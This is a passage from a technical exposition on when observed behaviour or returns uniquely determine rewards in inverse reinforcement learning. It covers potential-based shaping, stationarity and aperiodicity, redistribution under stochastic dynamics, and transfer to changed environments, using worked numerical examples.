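We can use the converse to count the independent invisible changes. A potential on the traveller's graph consists of six numbers, one for each state. The potential that grows by a factor of 1/γ at each date changes no reward, so five independent invisible changes remain. Three of them are per-period constants. Of the two extra changes, one raises the potential of A relative to B, and the other raises the potential of C relative to D.

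The rank test gives the same number. With eight outcomes in three periods, a unique solution would need a rank of 8 − 3 + 1 = 6. The rank is only 4, because there are four routes and each has its own middle transition.

For a process with T steps, let n_t be the number of states that a trajectory can occupy at date t. If rewards may vary by date, the potentials have one free number for each state at each intermediate date. Comparing states at the same date is what distinguishes a potential from a per-period constant, so

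extra freedom = (n₁ − 1) + (n₂ − 1) + … + (n_{T−1} − 1).

The formula leaves out the start because it is a single state, and the final states because an invisible change must give all of them the same potential. For the courier, who has two possible places at the one intermediate date, the formula again gives one.

The formula does not depend on how many transitions connect the states. Without the moves from A to D and from B to C, the traveller has two routes instead of four, but the extra freedom is still two. Adding a second way of travelling from A to C, with its own reward, also leaves it at two, because the new route's return shows how much better or worse the new way is than the old one.

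The numbers grow quickly on a larger graph. Suppose a robot crosses an eight-by-eight grid between opposite corners, moving only right or down. It makes 14 moves and has 3,432 possible routes. Besides the start and end, there are 62 squares, each of which the robot can reach at only one of the 13 intermediate dates, so the extra freedom is 62 − 13 = 49. Even knowing all 3,432 returns doesn't narrow down the rewards on the grid's 112 transitions any further.

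Uniqueness fails as soon as one intermediate date has two reachable states. This condition is much stricter than the one for menus. A dinner menu could lose four of its nine plans and still determine the rewards, because the remaining plans connected all the dishes. No set of routes can connect the transitions in that way. If the traveller can be at A or B, every route that enters A must also leave from A, so raising the rewards on all transitions into A can always be offset by lowering the rewards on all transitions out of A. The rewards are unique only if every intermediate date has a single reachable state and the traveller chooses among different ways of getting from one to the next. Any choice can then follow any other, so the set of trajectories is rectangular.

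### Scoring the states instead of the steps

The missing combinations result as much from how outcomes are described as from the routes themselves. Suppose the reward in each period depends only on the traveller's current state, not on where the traveller goes next. The outcomes are then A or B at one date and C or D at the next, and all four pairs are possible. The same graph now produces a rectangular set of outcome sequences, so only per-period constants remain undetectable.

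We can also see this from the potentials. The shaping term γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) can be part of a reward on states only if it does not depend on s′. A leads to both C and D, so C and D must have the same potential. The start leads to both A and B, so A and B must as well. Shaping with potentials that are equal across all states at the same date adds only a constant to each period's reward.

Rewards on states can't produce every list of returns. For state rewards to fit, the returns through A–C and B–D must have the same sum as those through A–D and B–C, as on the full dinner menu. In the table the sums are 6 + 8 = 14 and 9 + 7 = 16, so no rewards on states produce these returns. If the original reward from B to C were 4 instead of 8, the return through B and C would be 5, and state rewards would fit. The returns would then show that A adds 1 more than B and D adds 3 more than C.

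An analyst who assigns rewards to states assumes that the route between them makes no difference. Skalse and colleagues warn that this assumption may or may not be justified, and that restricting rewards to states narrows the choice of potentials but usually doesn't eliminate it. How much choice remains depends on how the states are connected. If A leads only to C and B only to D, the feasible pairs form two disconnected groups, which leaves one extra degree of freedom even for rewards on states.

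Letting the reward depend on the state and the action does not rule out potential-based shaping when actions have certain outcomes. The state and action then determine the next state, so the reward can include any potential-based shaping term. Adding an auxiliary state in the middle of each transition also turns rewards on transitions into rewards on states. The eight auxiliary states then carry the eight rewards, but only four of the 16 combinations are feasible, so the rewards are again open to shaping.

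Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some of the best-known analyses of what behaviour reveals about rewards allowed rewards to depend only on states, or on states and actions. When they let rewards also depend on the next state, they found additional ambiguity that those analyses had not captured.

### Constants per step and routes of different lengths

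A per-period constant is itself a potential, one that depends on the date and not on the state. To add b_t to every reward in period t, set Φ₀ = 0 and let

Φ_{t+1} = (Φ_t + b_t)/γ.

For a constant of 1 in each of the traveller's three periods, the potentials are 0, 2, 6 and 14. Halving each later potential and subtracting the one before it gives 1 every time, since 2/2 − 0 = 1, 6/2 − 2 = 1 and 14/2 − 6 = 1. Jenner and colleagues trace time-varying potentials to 2012 work by Devlin and Kudenko.

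If the constant is the same number c in every period and γ is below 1, the potential doesn't need to vary by date. Müller and Kudenko show that a potential of c/(γ − 1) at every state is enough, because γ·c/(γ − 1) − c/(γ − 1) = c. But this potential is not zero at the end, which matters when routes differ in length.

Suppose the traveller can also go from A straight to the end for a reward of 12. This route takes two steps and returns 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 10, which is 1 more than the best three-step route. Adding 8 to the reward of every step raises the two-step route's return by 8 + 4 = 12, to 22. It raises the return of each three-step route by 8 + 4 + 2 = 14, so the best of them now returns 23 and ranks above the two-step route.

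The potential behind this bonus is 8/(0.5 − 1) = −16 at every state, including the end. The leftover term at the end is −16 × 0.25 = −4 for the shortcut and −16 × 0.125 = −2 for the longer routes, and this difference of 2 produces the reversal. If we set the potential at the end to zero and keep −16 everywhere else, each step still gains 8 except the last one, which gains 16. Every route then gains exactly 16 whatever its length:

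8 + 0.5 × 16 = 16, and 8 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 16 = 16.

Adding the constant at every step for ever, even after the traveller has arrived, would have the same effect, since 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 16. But if the constant stops when the episode ends, a bonus per step favours longer routes and a penalty favours shorter ones. Müller and Kudenko criticise an earlier analysis of constant reward shifts for missing this.

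Their own method shifts the potential to help a learning program explore, but keeps it at zero in terminal states. This leaves the best policy unchanged, but the last step can carry a large bonus or penalty, like the 16 above. They warn that early in training this can pull the program towards any ending it has found, good or bad, or push it away from all of them.

With the shortcut, there are still five invisible changes, one for each of the potentials at start, A, B, C and D, with the end held at zero. But only two of them are now per-period constants, because a constant added in the third period would not affect the route that takes the shortcut. The other three are the extra freedom, which matches the formula. By the second date the traveller may be at C, at D or already at the end, so the sum is (2 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 3.

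### Exact returns, lotteries and rankings

Skalse and colleagues give general theorems for three kinds of information an observer might have about returns. They assume that the reward function is the same at every date. This assumption does not restrict the rewards on the traveller's graph, because each state there occurs at only one date. In all three cases, transitions that cannot be reached from a permitted start can have any reward.

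The exact returns of all trajectories determine the rewards up to potential-based shaping in which every start state has a potential of zero (Theorem 3.7). On the traveller's graph, the end is a terminal state and so also has a potential of zero, which leaves the potentials of A, B, C and D free. These four free potentials match the four degrees of freedom left when four independent returns constrain eight unknown rewards.

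If the observer knows only how lotteries over the trajectories rank, they also can't detect multiplying the rewards by a positive constant or shaping them with a potential that has the same value k, which can be any number, at every start state (Theorem 3.12). The proof combines the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with the converse above. The last column of the table gives an example with k = 9.

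Theorem 3.11 lists the same changes for the ranking of trajectories alone, but only as a lower bound on the changes that preserve it. Others are easy to find in the traveller's graph. Adding 2 to the reward from A to D raises the return of the best route from 9 to 10 and leaves the other three returns alone. The four routes keep their order, but the change is not potential-based shaping, because it widens the gap between the best route and the rest without changing the gaps among the other three. A ranking of lotteries would reveal the change, because the return of the route through B and D moves from two thirds of the way between the worst and best returns to halfway.

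Skalse and colleagues note that in some environments, the ranking stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the individual rewards and keeps zero rewards at zero. They left open exactly which changes preserve the ranking in general. The question is hard partly because the answer depends on how many close comparisons the environment contains, which the shape of the feasible set alone does not determine.

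### Utilities whose terms share a coordinate

Economists arrived at the same freedom from another direction. Qin and Rommeswinkel, whose theorem on shares came up with the fixed budget, obtained it from a more general result about utilities of the form

u(x, y, z) = f(x, z) + g(y, z).

Here x and y contribute separately once z is fixed, but both contributions may depend on z. If a traveller was at x yesterday, is at z today and will be at y tomorrow, then f is the reward for arriving at z and g is the reward for leaving it. Adding any function of z to one term and subtracting it from the other leaves the total unchanged, and a potential does this at an intermediate state.

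In their main theorem, every combination of x, y and z is possible, so the set of sequences is rectangular. The rewards are still not unique, because two neighbouring terms both depend on z. Only combinations of pairs are missing, since (x, z) can't occur together with (y, z′) if z and z′ differ.

Qin and Rommeswinkel started from a bare ranking over continuous outcomes, so they had to establish that such a score exists. One of their conditions is that preferences between values of x do not depend on y when z is fixed. This condition is not enough, because the scale might curve differently for different values of z. Suppose a person values positive amounts x and y at x + y under one value of z and at (x + y)² under another. For either value of z alone, the ranking matches that of a plain sum, but no single scale makes both additive. A second condition rules this out by requiring improvements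 that match under one value of z to match in the same way under another.

The result also extends to longer sequences, where each period's utility depends on that period and the one before. The motivating cases are people who form habits or grow tired of what they have just had. Suppose a diner's enjoyment of each dinner depends on that dinner and the previous evening's. Whenever Tuesday's dish is steak, we can add 10 to Tuesday's enjoyment and subtract 10 from Wednesday's without changing the total for any week of dinners. We therefore can't tell from the totals whether the diner loves steak but tires of it quickly, or hardly cares for it and enjoys the following dinner more.

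Qin and Rommeswinkel make the three-coordinate utility unique by normalising it. They choose a reference value of x and one of y, set f and g to zero at those values for every z, and put the remainder in a separate function h(z). The result is then unique up to scale and constants. For the longer sequences, they prove only that a score exists. Their later paper, *Quasi-separable preferences* (2024), gives a version of the three-coordinate theorem that covers subsets of products.

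We can normalise the traveller's rewards in a similar way by setting the rewards for the moves from A to C, from B to D, and from C and D to the end to zero. The four returns then determine the other rewards: 6 from start to A, 8 from start to B, 6 from A to D and −2 from B to C. If we instead set the reward from B to C to zero and leave the one from B to D free, the move from B to D has a reward of 2 and the move from start to B has a reward of 6. The sign of a single reward may therefore depend only on which moves we set to zero.

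Jenner and colleagues proposed choosing, from all the rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping, the one with the smallest weighted sum of squares, and they proved that exactly one always exists. This convention does not single out any transition. With equal weights, the rewards on the transitions out of each state add up to γ times the sum of the rewards on the transitions into it. The convention lets researchers compare two learned reward functions without mistaking shaping for a real difference.

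## Rewards that stay the same at every date

Most agents return to the same states many times, unlike the traveller, who could be in each state at only one date. For such agents, analysts usually assume a *stationary* reward, a single function R(s, a) that applies at every date. This assumption rules out most of the invisible changes found so far. In many environments, the only one left is adding the same constant to every reward.

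The environment in this section is deterministic. All trajectories start at the same state and have the same number of steps, and they may end at any state reachable in that many steps.

### Counting visits

Inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) asked when this method can recover a stationary reward. They used the maximum-entropy model, in which an agent maximises its expected return plus a bonus for the entropy, or unpredictability, of its choices. If outcomes are deterministic and there is one start state, the agent follows each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(G), where G is the return. As with noisy comparisons, the ratio of two such probabilities gives the difference between the returns, so someone who watches the agent for long enough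 learns every return up to a common constant. The rewards must then be worked out from the returns.

Suppose a ferry starts at an island and can sail to a northern or a southern port on the mainland. From either port it can only sail back. There are four state-action pairs, one for each crossing. The *path matrix* of Kim and colleagues has a row for each trajectory and a column for each pair, and its entries count how often the trajectory contains the pair. For four crossings it is:

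| Ports visited | Island to north | Island to south | North to island | South to island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, north | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| North, south | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South, north | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South, south | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The matrix in the rank test for menus had a separate column for each outcome in each period. Here a pair has the same reward whenever it occurs, so its columns merge into one. Multiplying the path matrix by the list of rewards gives the returns. If the four crossings earn 3, 5, 6 and 2, in the order of the columns, the returns are 18, 16, 16 and 14.

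Without discounting, the returns determine the rewards up to one constant exactly when the rank of the path matrix equals the number of pairs. If the rank is lower, some change to the rewards doesn't affect any return. That change can't be a constant, because adding c to every reward raises a four-step return by 4c. The ferry's matrix has rank 2, below the required 4. Its returns give only the value of a round trip, which is 9 through the northern port and 7 through the southern one.

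With discounting, a visit at date t counts as γᵗ instead of 1. The two middle rows then have different entries, but each return crossing still comes one step after its outbound crossing, so the rank stays at 2.

Stationarity is an assumption about the agent that can be inconsistent with the returns. If the reward is stationary and there is no discounting, two trajectories that contain the same state-action pairs in a different order must have equal returns. If the ferry's owner values north then south at 16 but south then north at 15, no stationary reward fits both values.

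### Cycles and the option to stay put

The ferry alternates between two classes of states, the island and the ports. If we add 1 to the reward for both outbound crossings and subtract 1 from the reward for both return crossings, every four-step return changes by 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. We can tell from the ferry's location whether the date is odd or even, so a stationary reward can have the same effect as constants that vary by date. Longer trajectories don't remove this ambiguity, because the ferry keeps alternating.

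If the ferry may also wait at the island for one period, waiting is a new pair with its own reward. We could try to hide the alternating change by also changing this reward by some amount x. A trajectory that waits once, makes a round trip and sails out again then changes by x + 1 − 1 + 1 = x + 1, and one that waits twice and then makes a round trip changes by 2x. Trajectories without waiting change by 0, so for all of them to change by the same amount, x would have to be both −1 and 0, which is impossible.

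If waiting is allowed, even two steps are enough to recover all five rewards from the returns. Waiting twice reveals the reward for waiting. Waiting once and then sailing reveals the reward for each outbound crossing, and each round trip then reveals the reward for its return crossing.

Kim and colleagues' theorem covers all such systems that are strongly connected, meaning that the agent can get from any pair to any other. A cycle is a path that returns to where it began, and a graph is *aperiodic* if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. By the theorem, if behaviour reveals the returns up to a constant and trajectories are long enough, the rewards are unique up to one constant exactly when the graph is aperiodic. The original ferry's graph is not aperiodic, because all its cycles have even length, but waiting adds a cycle of length 1 and so makes it aperiodic.

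The condition is easy to check, because an algorithm from 1977 finds the greatest common divisor of all the cycle lengths in time proportional to the number of links in the graph. Kim and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists who want to infer what mice value from how they move through a maze should use a maze that lets the mouse stay where it is. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) found that the rewards in a grid world stopped being unique once they removed the moves that leave the agent in place.

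The theorem also says how long is long enough. Suppose that, after some opening pair p, every pair can occur exactly T₀ steps later. Trajectories with at least 2T₀ + 1 pairs then determine the rewards. A short argument shows why this length suffices:

1. Every pair can occur at date T₀. Each pair therefore has a possible predecessor, so every pair can also occur at any later date.
2. In a trajectory with 2T₀ + 1 pairs, p can occur at date T₀, with T₀ pairs still to come. An invisible change must have the same total over those T₀ pairs however the trajectory continues.
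3. The pair p can also occur one date later, with only T₀ − 1 pairs to come. The change must therefore also have the same total over the first T₀ − 1 pairs after p.
4. Subtracting one total from the other leaves the change to the pair that comes T₀ steps after p, which must always be the same. Any pair can be in that position, so the change is the same for all pairs.

Discounting only multiplies the last term by a power of γ, so the argument still works. For the ferry that can wait, p is the waiting pair and T₀ is 2. The theorem therefore requires five steps, although two are enough.

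### Where the potentials went

As on the traveller's graph, a reward on state-action pairs can include any shaping term, and the terms along a trajectory sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The traveller's routes all ended at the same state. If trajectories can end at different states, Φ must have the same value at all of them, or the returns will shift by different amounts.

If no trajectory can end in a state, that state's potential can be chosen freely. The four-crossing ferry always ends at the island, so the potentials of both ports are free. Giving both ports a potential of 1 adds 1 to every outbound crossing and subtracts 1 from every return crossing, which is the alternating change. Giving only the northern port a potential of 1 moves one unit of reward from the crossing out of that port to the crossing into it. After five crossings the ferry ends at one of the ports, so their potentials must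 be equal. Two such trajectories that differ only in their final port have returns that differ by 2, which determines the difference between the two outbound rewards, so only the alternating change is left. In any periodic system, the possible endings all belong to one class of states, so some potentials are always free.

Even when every state is a possible ending, invisible changes can remain, because the potential may vary by date. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use a system with three states in which A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. It has cycles of lengths 2 and 3, so it is aperiodic. The table lists the states at which an agent that starts at A makes its choices:

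| Steps | States, in order | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, A, B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | A, B, A, C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | A, C, B, A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | A, B, A, B, A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | A, B, A, C, B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | A, C, B, A, B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | A, C, B, A, C | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With four steps, the agent can end at A, B or C, but it always makes exactly two of its choices at A. Adding 1 to every reward at A and subtracting 1 from every reward at B and C therefore changes no return. The potential for this change is 0 at the start, 1 at date 1 and 0 at date 2. At date 3 it is −1 at A and 1 at B and C, and it returns to 0 at the end. With five steps, one trajectory visits A three times and the others visit it twice, so the same change alters the returns.

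Cao and colleagues used such counts to state a general condition. Only a final reward, which they take as known, follows the last choice, so the probabilities of that choice determine the differences between the rewards of actions in the same state. If every state can occur at the last choice, which they call full access, only one unknown number per state remains, so it is enough to count visits to states rather than to state-action pairs. They list the discounted visit counts for every sequence of actions. Given full access, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the rank of this list equals the number of states, a condition they call full action-rank.

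In the three-state system the rank is 2 with four steps and 3 with five, so five is the shortest sufficient length. The general bounds for this system are higher. The theorem of Kim and colleagues requires 11 steps, since T₀ is 5. Cao and colleagues give a bound of d + R·R′, where d is the most steps the agent needs to reach any state from the start, and R and R′ are the lengths, with no common factor, of two cycles through the start. This gives 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 here. If the agent can stay put at the start, their bound falls to d + 1, which is 2 for the ferry that can wait.

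The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking the rank directly soon becomes impractical. Shehab, Aspeel and their co-authors found an equivalent test that takes only polynomial time.

An agent whose tastes change from time to time violates the stationarity assumption, but allowing a new reward at every date would bring back the full freedom of potentials that vary by date. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for a reward that explains the behaviour and changes as seldom as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the last date, extends each stretch for as long as one reward can explain the choices, and then starts another. The result depends on the assumption that changes are rare, because rewards that change at every step would also fit the behaviour.

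### Processes that never end

If γ is below 1 and trajectories go on for ever, there is no last state to reveal the potential. Cao and colleagues show how much freedom this leaves in a single environment. Suppose an observer knows exactly how likely the agent is to choose each action in each state, and every action has some positive probability π(a|s). We may pick any function v on the states, and exactly one reward then makes this behaviour optimal and gives each state s the value v(s). When actions have certain outcomes, that reward is

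R(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·v(s′),

where λ is the weight of the entropy bonus. Switching from one v to another adds a potential-based shaping term to the reward. The potentials that the free last state pinned down are invisible again.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, there are n·k rewards. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so behaviour gives only n·(k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. One of these is the per-period constant. The ferry that can wait has five rewards, but its behaviour gives only two numbers, both from the island, because it has no choice at the ports. That leaves three free numbers, one per state. With two steps and a free ending, only the constant was left free.

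Economists had already found this result. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) traces it to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on dynamic discrete choice, a model of repeated decisions that is mathematically equivalent to the maximum-entropy model. Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state, and behaviour then determines all the other rewards. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacement, and its cost comes from outside the behavioural data. Cao and colleagues instead obtain the missing information by observing the agent in a second environment.

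### Unique in theory but hard to recover

The reward is unique when the horizon is fixed at 50 steps, but an infinite horizon leaves one number per state undetermined. But with discounting, the two cases are almost the same in practice.

Take the ferry that can wait, with γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, and give the northern port a potential of 10. The reward for sailing there rises by 9 and the reward for sailing back falls by 10. These are large changes, but the return of a trajectory changes only if it ends at the northern port, and then by

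0.9⁵⁰ × 10 ≈ 0.005 × 10 = 0.05.

Suppose a person compares two trajectories that are equally good under the original rewards, one of which ends at the northern port. If the person's choices follow the exponential formula with β = 1, the changed rewards raise the probability of choosing that trajectory from 50% to about 51.3%. This difference reaches two standard errors after about 6,000 such comparisons. With a potential of 1 instead of 10, it takes about 600,000. If the trajectories also have 100 steps instead of 50, it takes more than 20 billion.

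A better estimation method can't avoid this. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how precisely n observed trajectories can determine d unknown reward parameters. They weighted the error in each direction by the curvature of the loss, which the estimate minimises. The loss doesn't change in a direction with no curvature, so rewards that differ only in that direction fit the data equally well. They proved that when each action has only one possible outcome and the model is correct, no method can make the weighted squared error shrink faster than d/n.

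In that setting, the curvature in a given direction is proportional to the variance of the resulting changes in return. If only the northern port's potential is unknown, giving its effect a weight of 0.005 instead of 1 multiplies the curvature by the square of 0.005. Estimating the potential to a given precision then takes about 38,000 times as many trajectories.

How bad the problem is also depends on which choices the observer sees. In Kim and colleagues' model, the discount applies to the rewards but not to the entropy bonus, so the agent's late choices become almost random. In Cao and colleagues' model, it applies to both, and the potential affects the last choice with a weight of 0.9. The weight is smaller for earlier choices, at 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, with 20 steps left, and it is again 0.005 at the start. Recordings of the last few choices may therefore reveal more about the potential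 than recordings of all the earlier ones.

Cao and colleagues make a similar point about their uniqueness results in general. Estimates of behaviour always contain some error, so the reward can be recovered stably only if the linear equations that determine it are well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data do not cause large errors in the solution.

### Rewards that depend on the state alone

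An analyst who can't observe the end of a process may still be able to rule out potentials by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. For the infinite discounted case, Kang states the exact condition. Behaviour determines such a reward up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only potentials Φ for which

Φ(s) − γ·E[Φ(s′) | s, a]

is the same for every action a in state s, where E denotes the average over possible next states. Any other potential with this property would turn one reward on states into another that explains the same behaviour.

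When each action has only one possible outcome, states that share a possible predecessor must have the same potential, as C and D did on the traveller's graph. We can link any two such states. If these links connect all the states, Φ must be constant and the reward is unique up to a constant. If they leave separate groups, each group can have its own potential. A start state to which the agent never returns has no predecessor, so it always forms its own group.

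The ferry can go from the island to either port, which links the ports to each other. If the ferry cannot wait at the island, nothing links the ports to the island, so the reward on states is not unique. If it can wait there, the island also leads to itself, which links all three states. The reward on states is then unique even if the process never ends, although a reward on state-action pairs would still be open to shaping.

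This condition is stricter than aperiodicity. In a periodic system, states that share a predecessor always belong to the same class, so the links can't connect all the states. Some aperiodic systems also fail the condition. In the three-state system, A leads to B and C, which links B and C, but only B leads to A. With γ = 0.9, lowering the reward at A by 1 and raising the reward at B by 0.9 changes the return of every infinite trajectory from A by the same amount, because each later visit to A comes one step after a visit to B and the two changes cancel.

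The same condition limits adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method designed to learn a reward and a potential separately so that the reward carries over to new environments. Kang shows that the method recovers a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant, if actions have deterministic outcomes, the links connect all the states, and training reaches its exact optimum. If the learned reward may also depend on the action, the method can move any potential into it without changing the fit to the data.

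Cao and colleagues provide a test of whether any reward on states can explain the behaviour. They derive one equation for each state and action, with only one unknown per state, so in a system with many actions, most patterns of behaviour cannot be explained by such a reward. An analyst can therefore often check the assumption against the data before relying on it to remove the potentials.

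## Chance transitions and a change of environment

The ferry's captain always knew where a crossing would end, but in some environments the next state depends partly on chance. A reward on transitions can then depend on where the agent lands, while a reward on state-action pairs can't. This difference affects which changes of reward can't be detected and whether a reward learned in one environment still works in another.

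Suppose an agent at a start state can take action x or action y. Action x gives no reward and leads to state A or state B with equal chance. One more step leads from either state to the end, with a reward of 0.5 from A and 0 from B. Action y leads straight to the end and gives a reward of 0.2. With no discounting, x returns 0.25 on average, so it is slightly better than y.

The table compares these rewards with three altered versions. Both kinds of shaping use a potential of 1 at A, −1 at B and 0 at the start and the end. The reward for y is 0.2 in every version.

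| | True reward | Shaping on transitions | Shaping on state-action pairs | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start → A | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| start → B | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| A → end | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B → end | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Return through A** | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Return through B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average return of x** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### Cancellation on average

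Shaping on transitions works as it did for the traveller. The potentials cancel along each route, so both returns stay the same.

A reward on state-action pairs must give x the same reward wherever it leads, so it can include only the average of the shaping term over the possible next states:

γ·E[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s).

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtain this form by averaging transition rewards in the same way. For x the average is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, so its reward doesn't change. But the reward for leaving A still falls by 1 and that for leaving B rises by 1. The route through A now returns −0.5 and the route through B returns 1.

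Over T steps, the added terms sum to

γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) + Σ γᵗ⁺¹·(E[Φ(s_{t+1}) | s_t, a_t] − Φ(s_{t+1})),

where the sum runs over all T steps. The terms before the sum are the ones that ordinary shaping leaves over. Each bracket is the gap between the expected potential of the next state and its actual potential, which is −1 if x leads to A and 1 if it leads to B. This gap averages zero whatever the agent has done before. If the potential at the end is zero, the expected return of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, although the returns of individual trajectories do not.

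An observer could detect the change from the exact returns, or from a person's ranking of the two routes, since their order has reversed, but not from the agent's choices between x and y. A ranking of all lotteries over trajectories would compare a guaranteed trip through A with a guaranteed trip through B, but no policy can guarantee either, because the dynamics allow the agent only an even gamble between them.

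### Redistribution over next states

The last column of the table changes only the rewards for the first step, by lowering the one for reaching A and raising the one for reaching B. Skalse and colleagues call such a change *S′-redistribution*, where S′ stands for the next state. It may change the rewards on transitions in any way that keeps the average

E[R(s, a, S′)]

the same for every state s and action a.

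Redistributing reward among the possible next states doesn't change any policy's expected return. The probability that the agent moves from s to s′ by action a at date t is the chance of being in s at date t, times the chance of choosing a there, times the chance that a leads to s′. The agent's choices can affect the first two factors, but the third depends only on the dynamics. The rewards for the possible next states therefore affect expected return only through their average under the dynamics, which redistribution preserves.

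The realised returns in the last two columns are the same because shaping on state-action pairs amounts to shaping on transitions and then applying this redistribution. The redistribution replaces the first-step rewards of 1 and −1 with their average.

Redistribution is not a form of shaping on transitions. The rewards for leaving A and B stay the same, so a potential that produced this change would need equal values at A, B and the end. But the first-step rewards change by different amounts, which would require different values at A and B. In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) proved that shaping on transitions preserves the optimal policy of an agent with an entropy bonus. Redistribution is a counterexample to their further claim that no other change of reward does. For that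 claim they relied on the result of Cao and colleagues for a single environment, which concerns rewards on state-action pairs. For rewards on transitions, Skalse and colleagues proved that the optimal policy of such an agent determines the reward only up to shaping and redistribution combined.

More detailed data on expected returns wouldn't help. The *Q-function* gives the expected return of taking each action in each state and then following some policy. It determines the reward up to redistribution, so it rules out shaping but doesn't determine how the reward depends on the next state. Exact trajectory returns reveal redistribution but not all shaping. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest combining sources whose ambiguities differ. In the example, the Q-function shows that leaving A earns 0.5 and leaving B earns 0. The two routes also return 0.5 and 0, so both first steps must earn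 nothing.

If the reward may depend only on the state and the action, redistribution disappears altogether. The averaged form of shaping remains.

### When the dynamics change

Now suppose x always leads to A and nothing else changes. Under the true reward, x returns 0.5 and y still returns 0.2, so x is better. Under either of the rewards in the last two columns, x returns −0.5, so y looks better. An agent trained on one of these rewards would lose 0.3 in true return by taking y, although both rewards explained every choice in the old environment perfectly.

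Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues applies to rewards on transitions and any two sets of dynamics, old and new. Suppose we assign an arbitrary number to each state-action pair whose next-state probabilities differ between the two, however slightly. Skalse and colleagues proved that the true reward can be redistributed so that its averages stay the same under the old dynamics but exactly equal the assigned numbers for those pairs under the new dynamics.

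For each pair, the proof solves two linear equations in the rewards for the possible next states. The average of these rewards under the old probabilities must equal the true average, and their average under the new probabilities must equal the chosen number. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

For example, suppose the chance that x leads to A rises only from 50% to 51%, and we want the first step to have an average reward of −10 instead of 0. A reward of −500 for reaching A and 500 for reaching B achieves this, because the average is 0 under the old dynamics and 0.51 × (−500) + 0.49 × 500 = −10 under the new ones.

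Skalse and colleagues conclude that a very wide range of data sources is too ambiguous to guarantee that a learned reward will transfer, even from a simulator to a slightly different real environment. In practice, the effect of a small change in the dynamics depends on the size of the rewards. If every transition's reward is between -1 and 1, raising a transition's probability from 50% to 51% can change the average reward by at most 0.02. The theorem puts no bound on the rewards, so it rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that small changes in the dynamics usually do much harm.

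*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) uses the same sensitivity in reverse to infer unknown dynamics from the optimal actions for known rewards. If two sets of dynamics differ for some action, some reward on transitions averages zero under one but not the other. The optimal actions for all rewards on transitions therefore determine the next-state probabilities wherever the agent has a choice. If rewards depend only on the state and action, the optimal actions for all of them still leave an n(n − 1)-dimensional family of possible dynamics when there are n states and all transition probabilities are positive.

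Theorem 4.2 doesn't apply to rewards on state-action pairs, but the third column of the table shows that these rewards can also fail to transfer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a general result for agents that may also face limits on expected costs, such as safety rules. They showed that every reward that explains an agent's behaviour also predicts it under all dynamics close to the original, and for every level of the limits, only when the data determine the reward up to a constant. A single environment with more than one state never provides such data unless the analyst restricts the possible rewards in advance.

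The limits can hide more about the rewards than the dynamics do. In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. With an entropy bonus, it would take the better action 88% of the time, but a safety rule caps this at 75%, so it stays at the cap. Any difference between the rewards of about 1.1 or more would produce the same behaviour, so an observer can't tell how often the agent would take the better action without the rule.

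### Learning from a second environment

Data from a second environment can remove much of this ambiguity. Suppose the agent has an entropy bonus with weight 1, so the log-odds of choosing x over y equal the difference between their expected returns. In the first environment, x leads to A or B with equal chance, and the agent takes x about 51.2% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.05. In the second, x always leads to A, and the agent takes x about 57.4% of the time, which corresponds to 0.3. Raising the chance of A from a half to 1 adds 0.25 to the difference, so A must be worth 0.5 more than B. This rules out the third column of the table, under which the agent would take x only about 33% of the time in the second environment.

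Apart from a constant on the first step, the rewards can still change in one way without affecting the expected returns. If we add 1 to the reward for leaving A and for leaving B, and subtract 1 from the reward for taking x, the expected returns stay the same in both environments. A different discount factor can reveal this change. With γ = 0.8 and x always leading to A, x is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the difference from y falls from 0.3 to 0.2. This drop of 0.1 is the fifth of the reward for leaving A that discounting removes, so the full reward must be 0.5.

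Cao and colleagues turned this idea into a general theorem for processes that never end. In each environment, the agent's behaviour leaves the averaged form of shaping free. A change of reward is invisible in both environments only if some pair of potentials satisfies

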